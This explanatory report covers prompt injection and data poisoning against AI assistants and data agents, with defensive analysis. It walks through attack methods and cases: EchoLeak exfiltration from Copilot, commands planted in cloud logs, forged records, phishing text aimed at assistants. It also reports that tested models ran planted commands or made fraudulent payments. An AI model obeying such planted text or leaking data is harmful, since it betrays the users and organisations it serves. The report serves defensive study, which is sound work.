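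The behaviour that Souly and colleagues implanted had no competition in the training data, because no ordinary document shows what should follow the trigger phrase. A false claim about vaccines, however, competes with a great deal of accurate text. Success may therefore depend on the number of planted documents for a trigger and on their share of the training data for a belief, though neither experiment tested this. The two results together don't establish that 250 articles could teach any model that the neighbouring country burned down the depot.

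If the share does matter, a large training set makes the attack much more laborious. Suppose a developer uses 15 trillion tokens and an article has 500. Then 0.001% of the set is:

15,000,000,000,000 × 0.00001 ÷ 500 = 300,000 articles

Pravda published about that many every month in 2024, but across all topics, and a developer who removed duplicates would discard many of them.

Neither experiment shows what would happen in the largest models. The 13-billion-parameter model that DFRLab calls very large is less than a fifth the size of the 70-billion-parameter Llama in the jailbreak tests, and the leading models of 2026 are probably much larger still. The researchers also put the planted text straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. Developers routinely change a model's answers with further training, so DFRLab's claim that a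 poisoned model can only be fixed by retraining it completely is probably too strong. Training data can also improve a model's answers. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that including fact-checks may greatly improve performance on such questions.

### Old habits of source criticism

techUK's *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, written when GPT-4 was new, predicted that models would help search and summarise large collections, but compared them to an extremely junior analyst whose work needs supervision. It warned that naive trust in models could expose analysts to substantial misinformation, and called for models to provide verifiable sources and the evidence for and against their conclusions.

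Investigators used to read and judge sources themselves. In *When the Source Attacks Back* (2026), the open-source investigator Nico Dekens argues that because an AI tool now often selects, translates and summarises the material first, an attacker need only influence the tool. He expects the resulting failures to be hard to notice. A summary might leave out the one post that contradicts the rest, and a team could spend days on the wrong person or place. He offers this as a warning and doesn't report a case in which it happened. He recommends that investigators add to their usual checks by asking what a source's author might want their AI to do.

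Analysts still need to ask the usual questions about a claim, starting with where it first appeared, even when the model cites a source. NPR describes an answer in which Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video imitating *Le Point*. NPR also cites a study that found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the pages the summaries cited. Analysts therefore need to open the cited page and confirm that the named publisher published it.

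Readers can't easily tell from a model's answer whether its sources are independent, because ten links look like ten sources. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR analysed the German edition of Pravda and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. Articles that all copy the same channel amount to one source. Combining several pages so that a small number of them can't decide the answer would not help if the system counted each copy as a separate source.

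Corroboration means finding support from someone who could have known about the event independently. A model can help if the analyst asks for contrary evidence and searches in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish, which a chatbot found and summarised for him. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better, but that answer does not corroborate the first if both are based on the same pages.

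The need for corroboration is greatest in a data void, where it is hardest to find. The story about the fuel depot may have gone uncontradicted only because no reporter has been there. The analyst can look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's account, such as satellite images or fire-service records. If there is none, and every article leads back to one Telegram channel, the analyst can honestly report only that one source of unknown reliability blames the neighbouring country.

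## Data agents that run queries and commands

A false page about the fuel depot does no harm until somebody believes the assistant's answer. But many organisations now give models tools to query databases, send messages or run commands on servers. A sentence planted in something such an agent reads can make it act before anyone has had a chance to question its conclusions.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. The agent's software sends the model the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model gives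 a final answer.

Planted text usually reaches the agent in a tool's result and normally stays in the context window for later rounds. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent why more customers are returning kettles. The agent queries the returns table and reads the customers' comments, one of which contains a planted sentence. That sentence can influence which query the agent runs next, what it concludes from the result, and whom it tells.

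### From a question to a query

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job-listing site with a chatbot to study attacks on models that query databases. When a user asked for the best-paid jobs in London, the software sent the model the question and a description of the database's tables. The model wrote an SQL query, the software ran it, and the model turned the results into an answer.

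Parameterised queries don't protect this kind of system, because the model itself turns the user's words into a valid database query.

With the standard prompt, a user could ask in ordinary English to change someone else's phone number, and the model would write a query that did so. This worked in all 30 attempts. The researchers then added rules to the prompt about what the model must not do, but reworded requests got past the rules every time.

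An attacker could also influence other users' answers by submitting a record through the site's ordinary forms. One planted record made the chatbot report that there were no jobs. This always worked on a simple version that ran one query per question, and worked 60% of the time on an agent that could run several. But the agent was also vulnerable to a more serious attack, in which a planted record made it run an extra query chosen by the attacker while it answered another user's harmless question.

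These results came from GPT-3.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting problem was that the chatbot's database account could read and change every table. Pedro and colleagues proposed restricting that account, rewriting queries before running them, having a second model check for manipulation, or putting the necessary data in the prompt so that the model doesn't need to query the database. All four worked in preliminary tests.

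Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, place the database attack in a wider class. A model's output can also become a web request, part of a web page or a command, and each is dangerous if the receiving software trusts it. They argue that the model usually acts as a confused deputy, giving an outsider a way to reach a weakness that already exists in the software. In their tests of forged web requests, seven models differed widely in how easily attackers could manipulate them. A better model can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove the weakness in the software.

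Planted text can also distort the result of a query that the agent is allowed to run. Suppose the shop's agent has to calculate what share of 1,000 reviewers like the kettle, and the true answer is 80%. Someone working for the manufacturer claims in a review that all reviews from before June concern an older, withdrawn model. The agent then adds a date condition to its query to exclude them. If 360 of the 400 later reviews are positive, it reports 90%. The arithmetic is correct, and restricting the database account wouldn't help because the query only reads data. An employee who saw the query might notice the date condition and ask where it came from.

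### Commands found in a log

Companies also use agents to investigate faults in their cloud systems, and often let them make repairs. In April 2026, Shah tested how such agents respond to commands planted in logs, which is possible because error messages often repeat whatever a user typed. His LogJack benchmark has 42 test items in five kinds of cloud record: application logs, error reports, software build output, records of account activity, and logs from small programs that run on demand. Thirty-two items contain a planted command, and ten are harmless controls.

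Eight models were tested on each item five times under three sets of instructions. The active version told the agent that it could investigate and fix problems. The passive version told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the encouraged version told it to carry out fixes directly. The test software intercepted every command, so no dangerous command ran.

| Model | Active: planted command, word for word | Active: any dangerous command | Active: any dangerous command, harmless items | Passive: planted command, word for word |
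|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials, so the planted text may have affected it even though it never issued a planted command word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials, but this is weak evidence of manipulation because it did so about as often on harmless items. It did, however, reproduce the attacker's own command in 8.8% of its trials. Llama issued dangerous commands even without an attacker. The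 comparison with the controls is rough because some controls describe repairs that staff had already completed, which a careless agent might repeat.

In one kind of failure, a model detected the attack but still carried out part of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the outside address it would have sent data to, but then issued the rest, which changed a setting in a live system. The model seems to have treated the rest as an ordinary repair once the most suspicious part was gone. It should also have checked whether anyone with authority had requested the change. Shah doesn't say how often this happened. A count of commands copied word for word would miss this failure, and a count of detected attacks would record it as a successful defence.

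He concludes more generally that detecting an attack doesn't prevent a model from acting on it. The Gemini case is better evidence for this than his totals, which don't prove it. Sonnet detected an injection in 115 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31, but these two groups of trials may not overlap, since they add up to only 146.

Planted commands worked better when they looked like official repair procedures. GPT-4o resisted one blatant command in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure. Log formatting also hid injections from commercial filters. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when it appeared outside a log.

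Telling the agent not to make repairs almost eliminated the attack on seven of the eight models, but Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials. An agent without a tool for making changes couldn't have carried out any of these commands, whatever its instructions. Many real agents would be less exposed, because the tools in the test accepted any command. Newer models have replaced most of those tested.

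### One e-mail and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's e-mail, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot disclose private data by sending the employee a single e-mail. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as the first known attack on an AI agent that doesn't require the victim to click on anything.

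The e-mail contained hidden instructions to Copilot. According to Infostart, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail as a relevant source when the employee later asked it a question. Copilot then put private information that the employee had permission to see into a web address. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the employee's software automatically fetched an image from this address, which sent the data out. The attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links, and it used a Microsoft web domain that the software trusted.

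Microsoft says in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both assumed that an attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also assumed that the attack can affect systems beyond the vulnerable one and alter some data.

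Nobody has reported criminals using EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation status as "none" on 14 June 2025, and Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Aim Security's co-founder, Adir Gruss, also knew of no evidence that attackers had targeted customers, although Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders can't easily check whether anyone exploited the flaw.

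The repair took five months, which Gruss considered very long. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The Microsoft Security Response Center has since disclosed another flaw that could expose information from the same product (*CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*).

### Phishing for the assistant

Some phishing e-mails now contain text meant for the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October. The e-mail looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment. If an employee overlooked the e-mail, hidden instructions could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text that instructed an assistant to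 add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

An e-mail can have a formatted version and a plain-text version. IEEE Spectrum quotes Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint, who has seen attacks in which the two are completely different. The employee sees the formatted version, while an AI assistant may read instructions in the plain-text one.

Some attackers target the filter that decides whether an e-mail reaches the inbox. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, they hide long, harmless texts in phishing e-mails, including an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel. These texts contain no command and seem intended to make the whole message look innocent. Sublime Security, which found them, saw a few dozen cases in one week but did not see the tactic work.

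Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) reports laboratory tests in which Permiso Security manipulated Copilot's summaries with specially written e-mails in Outlook and Teams. The Teams version was the most susceptible, but Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the instructions in the e-mails. The article points out that employees learn to distrust e-mails but tend to trust their assistant, so a false warning may be more convincing in a summary than in the original message.

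None of these reports gives a success rate for real phishing campaigns. Barracuda reported a campaign but didn't say how widespread it was, and Infostart knows of no confirmed case in which hidden text in a PDF invoice made an AI system transfer money.

### Outsiders' text that passes for trusted data

Developers have concentrated on stopping models from obeying commands in data. Choi and colleagues show that an agent can resist such commands and still take the wrong action because it misjudges which data it can trust. They call this Agent Data Injection. The term is narrower than data injection in general, because it applies only when the model mistakes an outsider's text for data supplied by a trusted system, such as a sender's name. An invented job in a résumé is data injection only in the general sense, because the model correctly reads it as the applicant's own claim.

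Suppose a manager tells an agent to use only the sales figures that a colleague, Alice, has e-mailed. The mail system supplies each sender's address, but the sender writes the message. An outsider sends a message that includes what looks like a second e-mail, with Alice's address and false figures. Ordinary software treats all of it as the outsider's message, but the model may treat it as two e-mails and use the false figures while still trying to do what the manager asked.

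Conventional software follows exact rules about which characters separate one record from the next, and it can mark characters in a message as ordinary text. A model uses learned patterns to separate records, so even an inexact imitation of a separator can mislead it. In 157 test cases, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON, a common format for structured records, and in 33.3% to 100% of attacks on web pages. In JSON, forging a complete record worked far better than adding a few loose fields, which succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

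The researchers then tested a complete agent running on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 49.1% of the 108 data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. Across the added defences, the highest success rate was 50.0% for data attacks and 0.7% for instruction injections. One filter flagged about a third of the instruction injections and none of the data attacks. The instruction injections came from an existing public collection, so developers may have already trained their models to resist similar ones. New instruction injections might have succeeded more often, but probably not nearly as often as the data attacks.

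Adding random labels that an outsider can't guess to the names of genuine fields cut the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% before. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history that the agent had to total. This is especially a problem for data analysis, where an agent often processes a whole table without examining individual rows. Only a design that restricts tool calls according to where the data came from stopped every attack, and it reduced the share of tasks completed to 36.5%.

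Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on real products. A planted product review could make three web-browsing agents click the wrong button, such as "Buy Now". Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran an outsider's command because it appeared to come from the person in charge of a software project. They could also approve an outsider's code after reading a forged record of a code check that never took place. These demonstrations show that the attack can work but don't measure how often it succeeds. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

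### The same mistake with more permissions

Suppose a company's agent summarises messages from suppliers, and an outsider has planted a false notice among them that one supplier has changed its bank account. If the summary repeats the notice, the consequences depend on what else the agent can do.

| Access | Result of the false notice | Chance to stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The summary gives the wrong account number | An employee can phone the supplier before paying |
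| Write | The agent also changes the number in the company's database | Someone must notice the change before the next payment |
| External send | The agent pays the outsider, or e-mails confidential payment records to them | Usually none once the money or data has gone |

Write access also hides the source of a mistake. An employee reading the summary can see that the new number came from an e-mail, but someone who later finds it in the database may assume a colleague checked it.

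Suppose that outsiders make 100 attempts, that one in ten deceives the agent, and that each concerns a payment of £20,000. With read-only access, an employee phones the supplier and catches nine false notices in ten. With write access, nobody checks. The losses are:

read-only: 100 × 10% × 10% × £20,000 = £20,000

write: 100 × 10% × £20,000 = £200,000

A model that was deceived half as often would reduce the second figure to £100,000, still five times the first. The rates are invented, but they show why a company may gain more by removing a permission than by buying a better model.

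Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a real website, disguised as software documentation, containing instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In an isolated test by the security company Zscaler, 26 models could make payments rather than only recommend them, and 4 made the fraudulent payment.

Read-only access doesn't prevent data theft if the agent can also send data out. EchoLeak could disclose data without changing any of the company's records. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) explains that the danger comes from combining private data, text from an attacker and a way to send information out. The shop's agent would have all three if it could read customers' addresses and public reviews and its answers could load images from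 other websites. Removing any one of the three would block this kind of theft.

Shah recommends that a person approve every command that changes a system. This helps only if the person can see what they are approving. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click an element without saying which one. The coding agents gave reasons for their commands, but those reasons relied on the forged data. A request to change a supplier's bank account should therefore show the original message and the sender's address as the mail system recorded it. The employee should then phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

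## Separating instructions from data, and what it leaves open

Removing a permission limits what a deceived agent can do, but most research on prompt injection tries to prevent the deception itself. Much of this research looks for an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection.

### What fixed SQL injection

A parameterised query works because the database engine settles the query's structure before it receives the user's text. When a visitor searches the kettle shop's website, the engine first receives the query with a gap where the search word will go. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only fill that gap.

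Some related attacks can be prevented by enforcing a separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of ARM processors that tag areas of memory with their purpose and enforce the tags. Language models have no such built-in separation, and he describes marking, training and detection as attempts to add one. He also warns that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and that safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins. A similar wave may follow if companies build models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

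### Marking and detection

The simplest defence is to label untrusted text. A developer can put it between markers or encode it so that it looks unlike an instruction, which researchers call spotlighting. The developer can also repeat the real task after the untrusted text. These methods can be used with any model, but they work only to the extent that the model treats the untrusted text as data.

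Detectors block text that resembles an injection, and work like the classifiers that developers use against jailbreaks. David C is wary of detectors that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated banking, travel and office accounts that contain text planted to redirect it. Six of the seven attacks tested succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence. The table gives the results for the seventh.

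| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 45.1% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the task | 90.0% | 17.6% | 58.2% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 77.5% | 22.2% | 68.8% |
| Spotlighting | 62.5% | 0.3% | 61.0% |
| Small detector (DeBERTa) | 40.0% | 3.6% | 19.8% |

Spotlighting nearly eliminated the attack, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. The detector ended a task whenever it raised an alarm. When there was no attack, every alarm was false, and the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before.

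Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 tasks and outsiders attack 10 of them. At the rates in the table, spotlighting would prevent four or five successful attacks and leave about 2,250 more tasks unfinished. That trade-off makes sense if each attack could empty a bank account, but not if it could only spoil a restaurant booking.

Ying and colleagues report better results for their own system, in which a second model checks each proposed tool call against the user's request without seeing the outside text. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agent lost an average of 1.45% of its usefulness. However, they wrote all the attacks in advance, so the comparison doesn't show how any of these defences would perform against someone who revises an attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt like this have defeated many published defences.

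### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train a model to give instructions different weight according to their source. The model learns to put the operator's standing instructions first, then the user's, and to treat anything in a tool's result as information only.

GPT-5.2 had this training, which probably explains why it obeyed almost none of the planted commands in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTSYS* that better instruction-following also makes a model more susceptible to injected instructions, but GPT-5.2's result suggests that developers can largely offset this.

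The same model often accepted forged data, because its training does not distinguish what a trusted system recorded from what an outsider wrote. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the training to include this distinction. A model trained this way might reject a forged sender's address, but it would still have to decide whether to believe a genuine sender.

### Steering the model's internal state

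As a model reads, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested whether text that a model is going to obey has a recognisable pattern in these numbers. He compared episodes that differed only in whether the model followed a planted instruction, and calculated the average difference between the two groups. He kept the resulting pattern only if subtracting it made the model obey planted instructions less often. On four of the five models, adding it also made the model obey them more often. (The fifth already obeyed every time, so it couldn't show an increase.)

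The finished defence subtracts the pattern from every token of every tool result. It doesn't decide which text is suspicious, so an attacker can't hide from it as they might from a detector.

Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 10% to 49% of the time without the defence and 0.6% to 7.9% with it, across five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. Russinovich also tested an adaptive attacker on two of the models. The defence cut its success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one and from 73% to 18.8% on the other.

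The models kept 93% to 100% of their ordinary usefulness by the main measure, but lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the altered text. Data analysis consists mostly of reasoning about outside text, so an organisation should measure this loss on its own work before adopting the method. Using the method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an API doesn't have.

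CounterSteer was weaker when the attacker left the agent's action unchanged and altered only a value in it, such as the recipient of an e-mail. Russinovich could read the model's choice of value in its activations only when the model was writing that value, and subtracting the activation pattern at that point didn't prevent the error. He recommends tracking where each value comes from.

### Settling the plan before reading the data

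Some system designs follow the order of a parameterised query, with the model settling its plan before it reads any untrusted data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) works through an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

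1. A privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the latest e-mail, extracts Bob's address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the e-mail to find the address. It can't use tools, and its answer must have the form of an e-mail address.
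4. The software marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the e-mail.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address isn't on the user's list, it asks the user to approve the message.

Suppose an outsider wrote the e-mail and included a command to forward the user's files. Only the quarantined model reads the command, and it has no tool for forwarding files. The outsider might still get that model to give the outsider's address as Bob's. An earlier design of Willison's had the two models but didn't track where values came from, so it would have sent the reminder to that address. CaMeL tracks this, so it would stop and ask the user before sending the reminder.

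CaMeL's creators claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL and confirmed this for commands, which hardly ever succeeded against any of them, but found that forged data was harder to stop.

| Version | Forged data accepted |
|---|---|
| Two models only, no tracking of sources | 25.0% |
| Normal, with tracking and rules | 23.1% |
| Strict, which also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

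The normal version did poorly because of a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value, the software lost the record of where it came from, so the rules didn't apply. The strict version is the design mentioned earlier, with which the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks. Progent, a simpler system with rules about the values an agent may use, let 22.2% of the forged data through and completed 81.4% of tasks.

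CaMeL also makes each task more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The increase can be much larger when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), output on 17 such tasks rose from about 13,000 to 456,000 tokens, although the tasks cost only $5.40 in total, about 32 cents each.

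Somebody must also write the rules and keep them current. If the rules are too strict, users face constant requests for approval and may start approving everything. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage security rules, because he finds it hard himself after two decades of work on secure software.

Wen and colleagues tried to keep more of the agent's flexibility. They noticed that planted text does more harm the earlier it arrives, because it can influence the agent at every later step. On tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived with the first call and 15.4% when it arrived with the second. In their system, a separate worker model handles each tool call, and only a value in a fixed format returns to the main model. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%. The agent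 completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence.

### A perfect score in simulated hiring

Most of these tests count unwanted actions. An employer using a model to screen applicants cares more about whether hidden text changes who gets through. In *ResumeShield*, Jay Barach measured this by comparing the results for each résumé with and without the planted text. He counted an attack as successful if the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, the verdict rose to the most favourable one, or the screener obeyed a planted command. In his simulation, obeying always produced the top score and verdict.

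He generated 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of them with planted commands. Half the commands used well-known phrases, and the other half were reworded to get past his own filter. The defence had three filters, which removed hidden text, normalised odd characters and deleted phrases that looked like commands. It also had a fence, made of markers around the résumé and a statement in the operator's instructions that nothing between them is a command.

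| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Phrase filter only | 61.1% |
| Hidden text removed only | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Fence only | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

The fence scored perfectly because the screener was a simple program that Barach wrote to obey every command outside the fence and none inside it. He acknowledges this, and expects a real language model to respect a fence only partly. When Pandey and Bhujang marked every field in security logs as untrusted, persona attacks on a real model still succeeded 15% of the time, which supports his expectation. Barach's 16.7% figure for filters is more informative, because it shows that rewording got 12 of the 72 commands past the whole set of filters. But the figure depends on how many rewordings he included.

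Barach also built a detector that flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés. The four it missed all contained reworded commands in plain view. A visible command is harder for software to find than a hidden one, but a recruiter might read it. The detector flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

Barach excluded visible false claims from the test. He writes that separation can't help if an applicant invents ten years of experience, because the system is evaluating the claim as data "exactly as intended".

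### Why an analysis must depend on its data

The problem with false claims would remain even if separation worked perfectly. A shop might want a summary that no single review could ever change, whatever that review or the others contained. But if a thousand real reviews were then replaced one at a time with a thousand different ones, the summary would stay the same at every step, so it would be identical for a kettle that everyone loves and one that catches fire.

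If a summary depends on the reviews it covers, changing a single review must sometimes change the summary. Someone who controls part of the data can therefore influence the result even if the model obeys no commands in it. The same is true of alerts, résumés and papers. For example, a model can't rank résumés without giving some weight to what applicants wrote.

The fix for SQL injection left the same gap. A parameterised query guarantees that the database stores a review as text, but the review can still be false. People seldom considered this a failure of the database because nobody expected it to judge reviews, whereas organisations use language models to do so.

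CaMeL's creators claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration", but these guarantees don't cover inaccurate summaries. The paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which shares three authors with CaMeL's, acknowledges this gap. If a user asks an assistant to e-mail today's schedule to the boss, a planted calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change what the e-mail says, even in designs that write the whole program in advance, as CaMeL does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, so a summary could pass a planted instruction on to a person who then follows it.

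For an assistant that sends e-mails, a misleading sentence may be a minor failure compared with sending the message to a criminal. It is a more serious failure for a model that analyses data, because text is all that model produces.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a harmless example of text influencing a model without the model obeying it. Howard and his colleagues asked Claude and Codex for an answer sheet to an algebra quiz with five visible questions. One version of the PDF also contained a hidden sixth question and several hidden instructions to AI models. Both assistants mostly ignored the instructions, and Codex stated that it was treating such notes as content. Both still solved the sixth question, which neither did when the PDF had no hidden text. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the test shows only that this kind of influence can happen.

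### How far one source can move a result

The argument shows only that some source can sometimes change the result. A given attacker may be unable to change it much, and a designer can often limit the change.

Suppose an assistant estimates from eleven reports how many people the fuel depot fire injured. Nine honest sources report 10, and two attackers report 100. The mean is:

(9 × 10 + 2 × 100) ÷ 11 = 290 ÷ 11 ≈ 26.4

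The median is the middle value when the reports are in order, so here it is the sixth, which is 10.

| Attackers among eleven sources | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 26.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 50.9 | 10 |
| 6 | 59.1 | 100 |

One attacker can move the mean to any value by reporting a large enough number. Reporting 1,000, for example, would raise it to 100. The median doesn't move until the attackers are a majority, and then they can set it to any value.

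The median is this stable only because the honest sources agree exactly. Suppose the nine instead report 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18. Their median is 10, but two attackers can raise it to 12 by reporting very high numbers or lower it to 8 by reporting very low ones. Attackers can shift the median further when honest sources disagree more, as they often do soon after an event.

A system can't take the median of free text, but it can first reduce each document to a short answer. In a design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each document, and a second step combines the answers. With a thousand reviews of a kettle, each copy would read one review and report only whether the buyer was satisfied, and an ordinary program would count the results. A command in one review could then change only that review's answer, which would move measured satisfaction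 by at most 0.1 percentage points. If one model read all the reviews together, the same command could change the entire summary.

RobustRAG, a 2024 design by Xiang and colleagues, takes a similar approach to retrieved documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite it as a precedent for combining answers in a way that tolerates tampering with some of them. They list product recommendation and résumé screening among the uses that suit map-reduce. If a language model combines the answers, they advise letting through only answers, such as numbers, that can't contain a command.

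Willison (2025), in a post named after the paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argues that we should assume anyone who gets text into a model controls everything it produces. He wonders whether an attacker could do damage with a name of 30 characters. His assumption is sensible when deciding what an agent may do. But if the model can answer only yes or no about one review, an attacker who fully controls the answer controls only one vote in a thousand.

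Some channels also matter little because the answer barely depends on them. If the shop asks only how many reviews arrived in June, and its own server recorded the dates, each review adds only one to the count, whatever the reviewer writes.

Limiting each review's influence with map-reduce takes a thousand model calls instead of one, and no copy of the model receives enough reviews to detect that 250 of them repeat the same phrase. A more serious problem is that a method that ignores a small number of attackers also ignores a small number of honest people who know something the others don't. If two buyers truthfully report that the kettle caught fire, the percentage of satisfied customers falls by at most 0.2 points, and the summary omits the most important fact in the reviews. A careful shop would send every report of danger to a person, but the competitor could then waste that person's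 time with false reports.

Totals are harder to protect than medians because a single false entry can change a total by any amount, unless the system limits the size of an entry or checks each one against a trusted record. Some false entries got past the random labels that Choi and colleagues tested.

### What operators can do

An operator can start by recording the provenance of each piece of text, including where it came from and who could have written it. David C passes on a rule for agents that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A similar rule would work for conclusions. A finding that rests only on an applicant's words deserves no more trust than those words, however confidently the model states it. Keeping the record is laborious because it has to survive every processing step. Choi and colleagues warn that detailed tracking often makes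 an agent less useful, particularly on long, loosely structured material such as web pages.

Limits on each source prevent one person from counting many times. The kettle shop could accept one review per purchase, so the competitor would have to buy 250 kettles to post 250 reviews. At £30 each, that would cost £7,500 instead of almost nothing. But the shop would lose honest reviews from people who received the kettle as a gift or bought it elsewhere. On the open web, the limit should apply to the original source, not to each site that copies it. Working out who copied whom takes time and is sometimes impossible.

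Independent checks use evidence that the attacker can't write. The shop can compare complaints about leaks with its record of returned kettles, and a code reviewer can use static analysis, whose findings don't depend on comments. Such evidence isn't always available, and it often answers only part of the question. A university can confirm that an applicant has a degree but not that she would be good at the job. Operators can also log what the model reads and does. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack if someone monitors the logs.

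When there are too many cases for people to read, they can read just those where manipulation could change the decision. Suppose an employer scores 300 applicants on a 100-point scale, with a pass mark of 70. Checked qualifications determine most of the score, and the model's impression of the rest of the résumé can add at most 5 points. The impression can change the result only for applicants whose qualifications earn 65 to 69 points. If there are 20 of them and a person spends ten minutes on each, the work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 50 hours for all 300. The drawback is that strengths nobody can check earn little credit, and unusual candidates may depend on those most.

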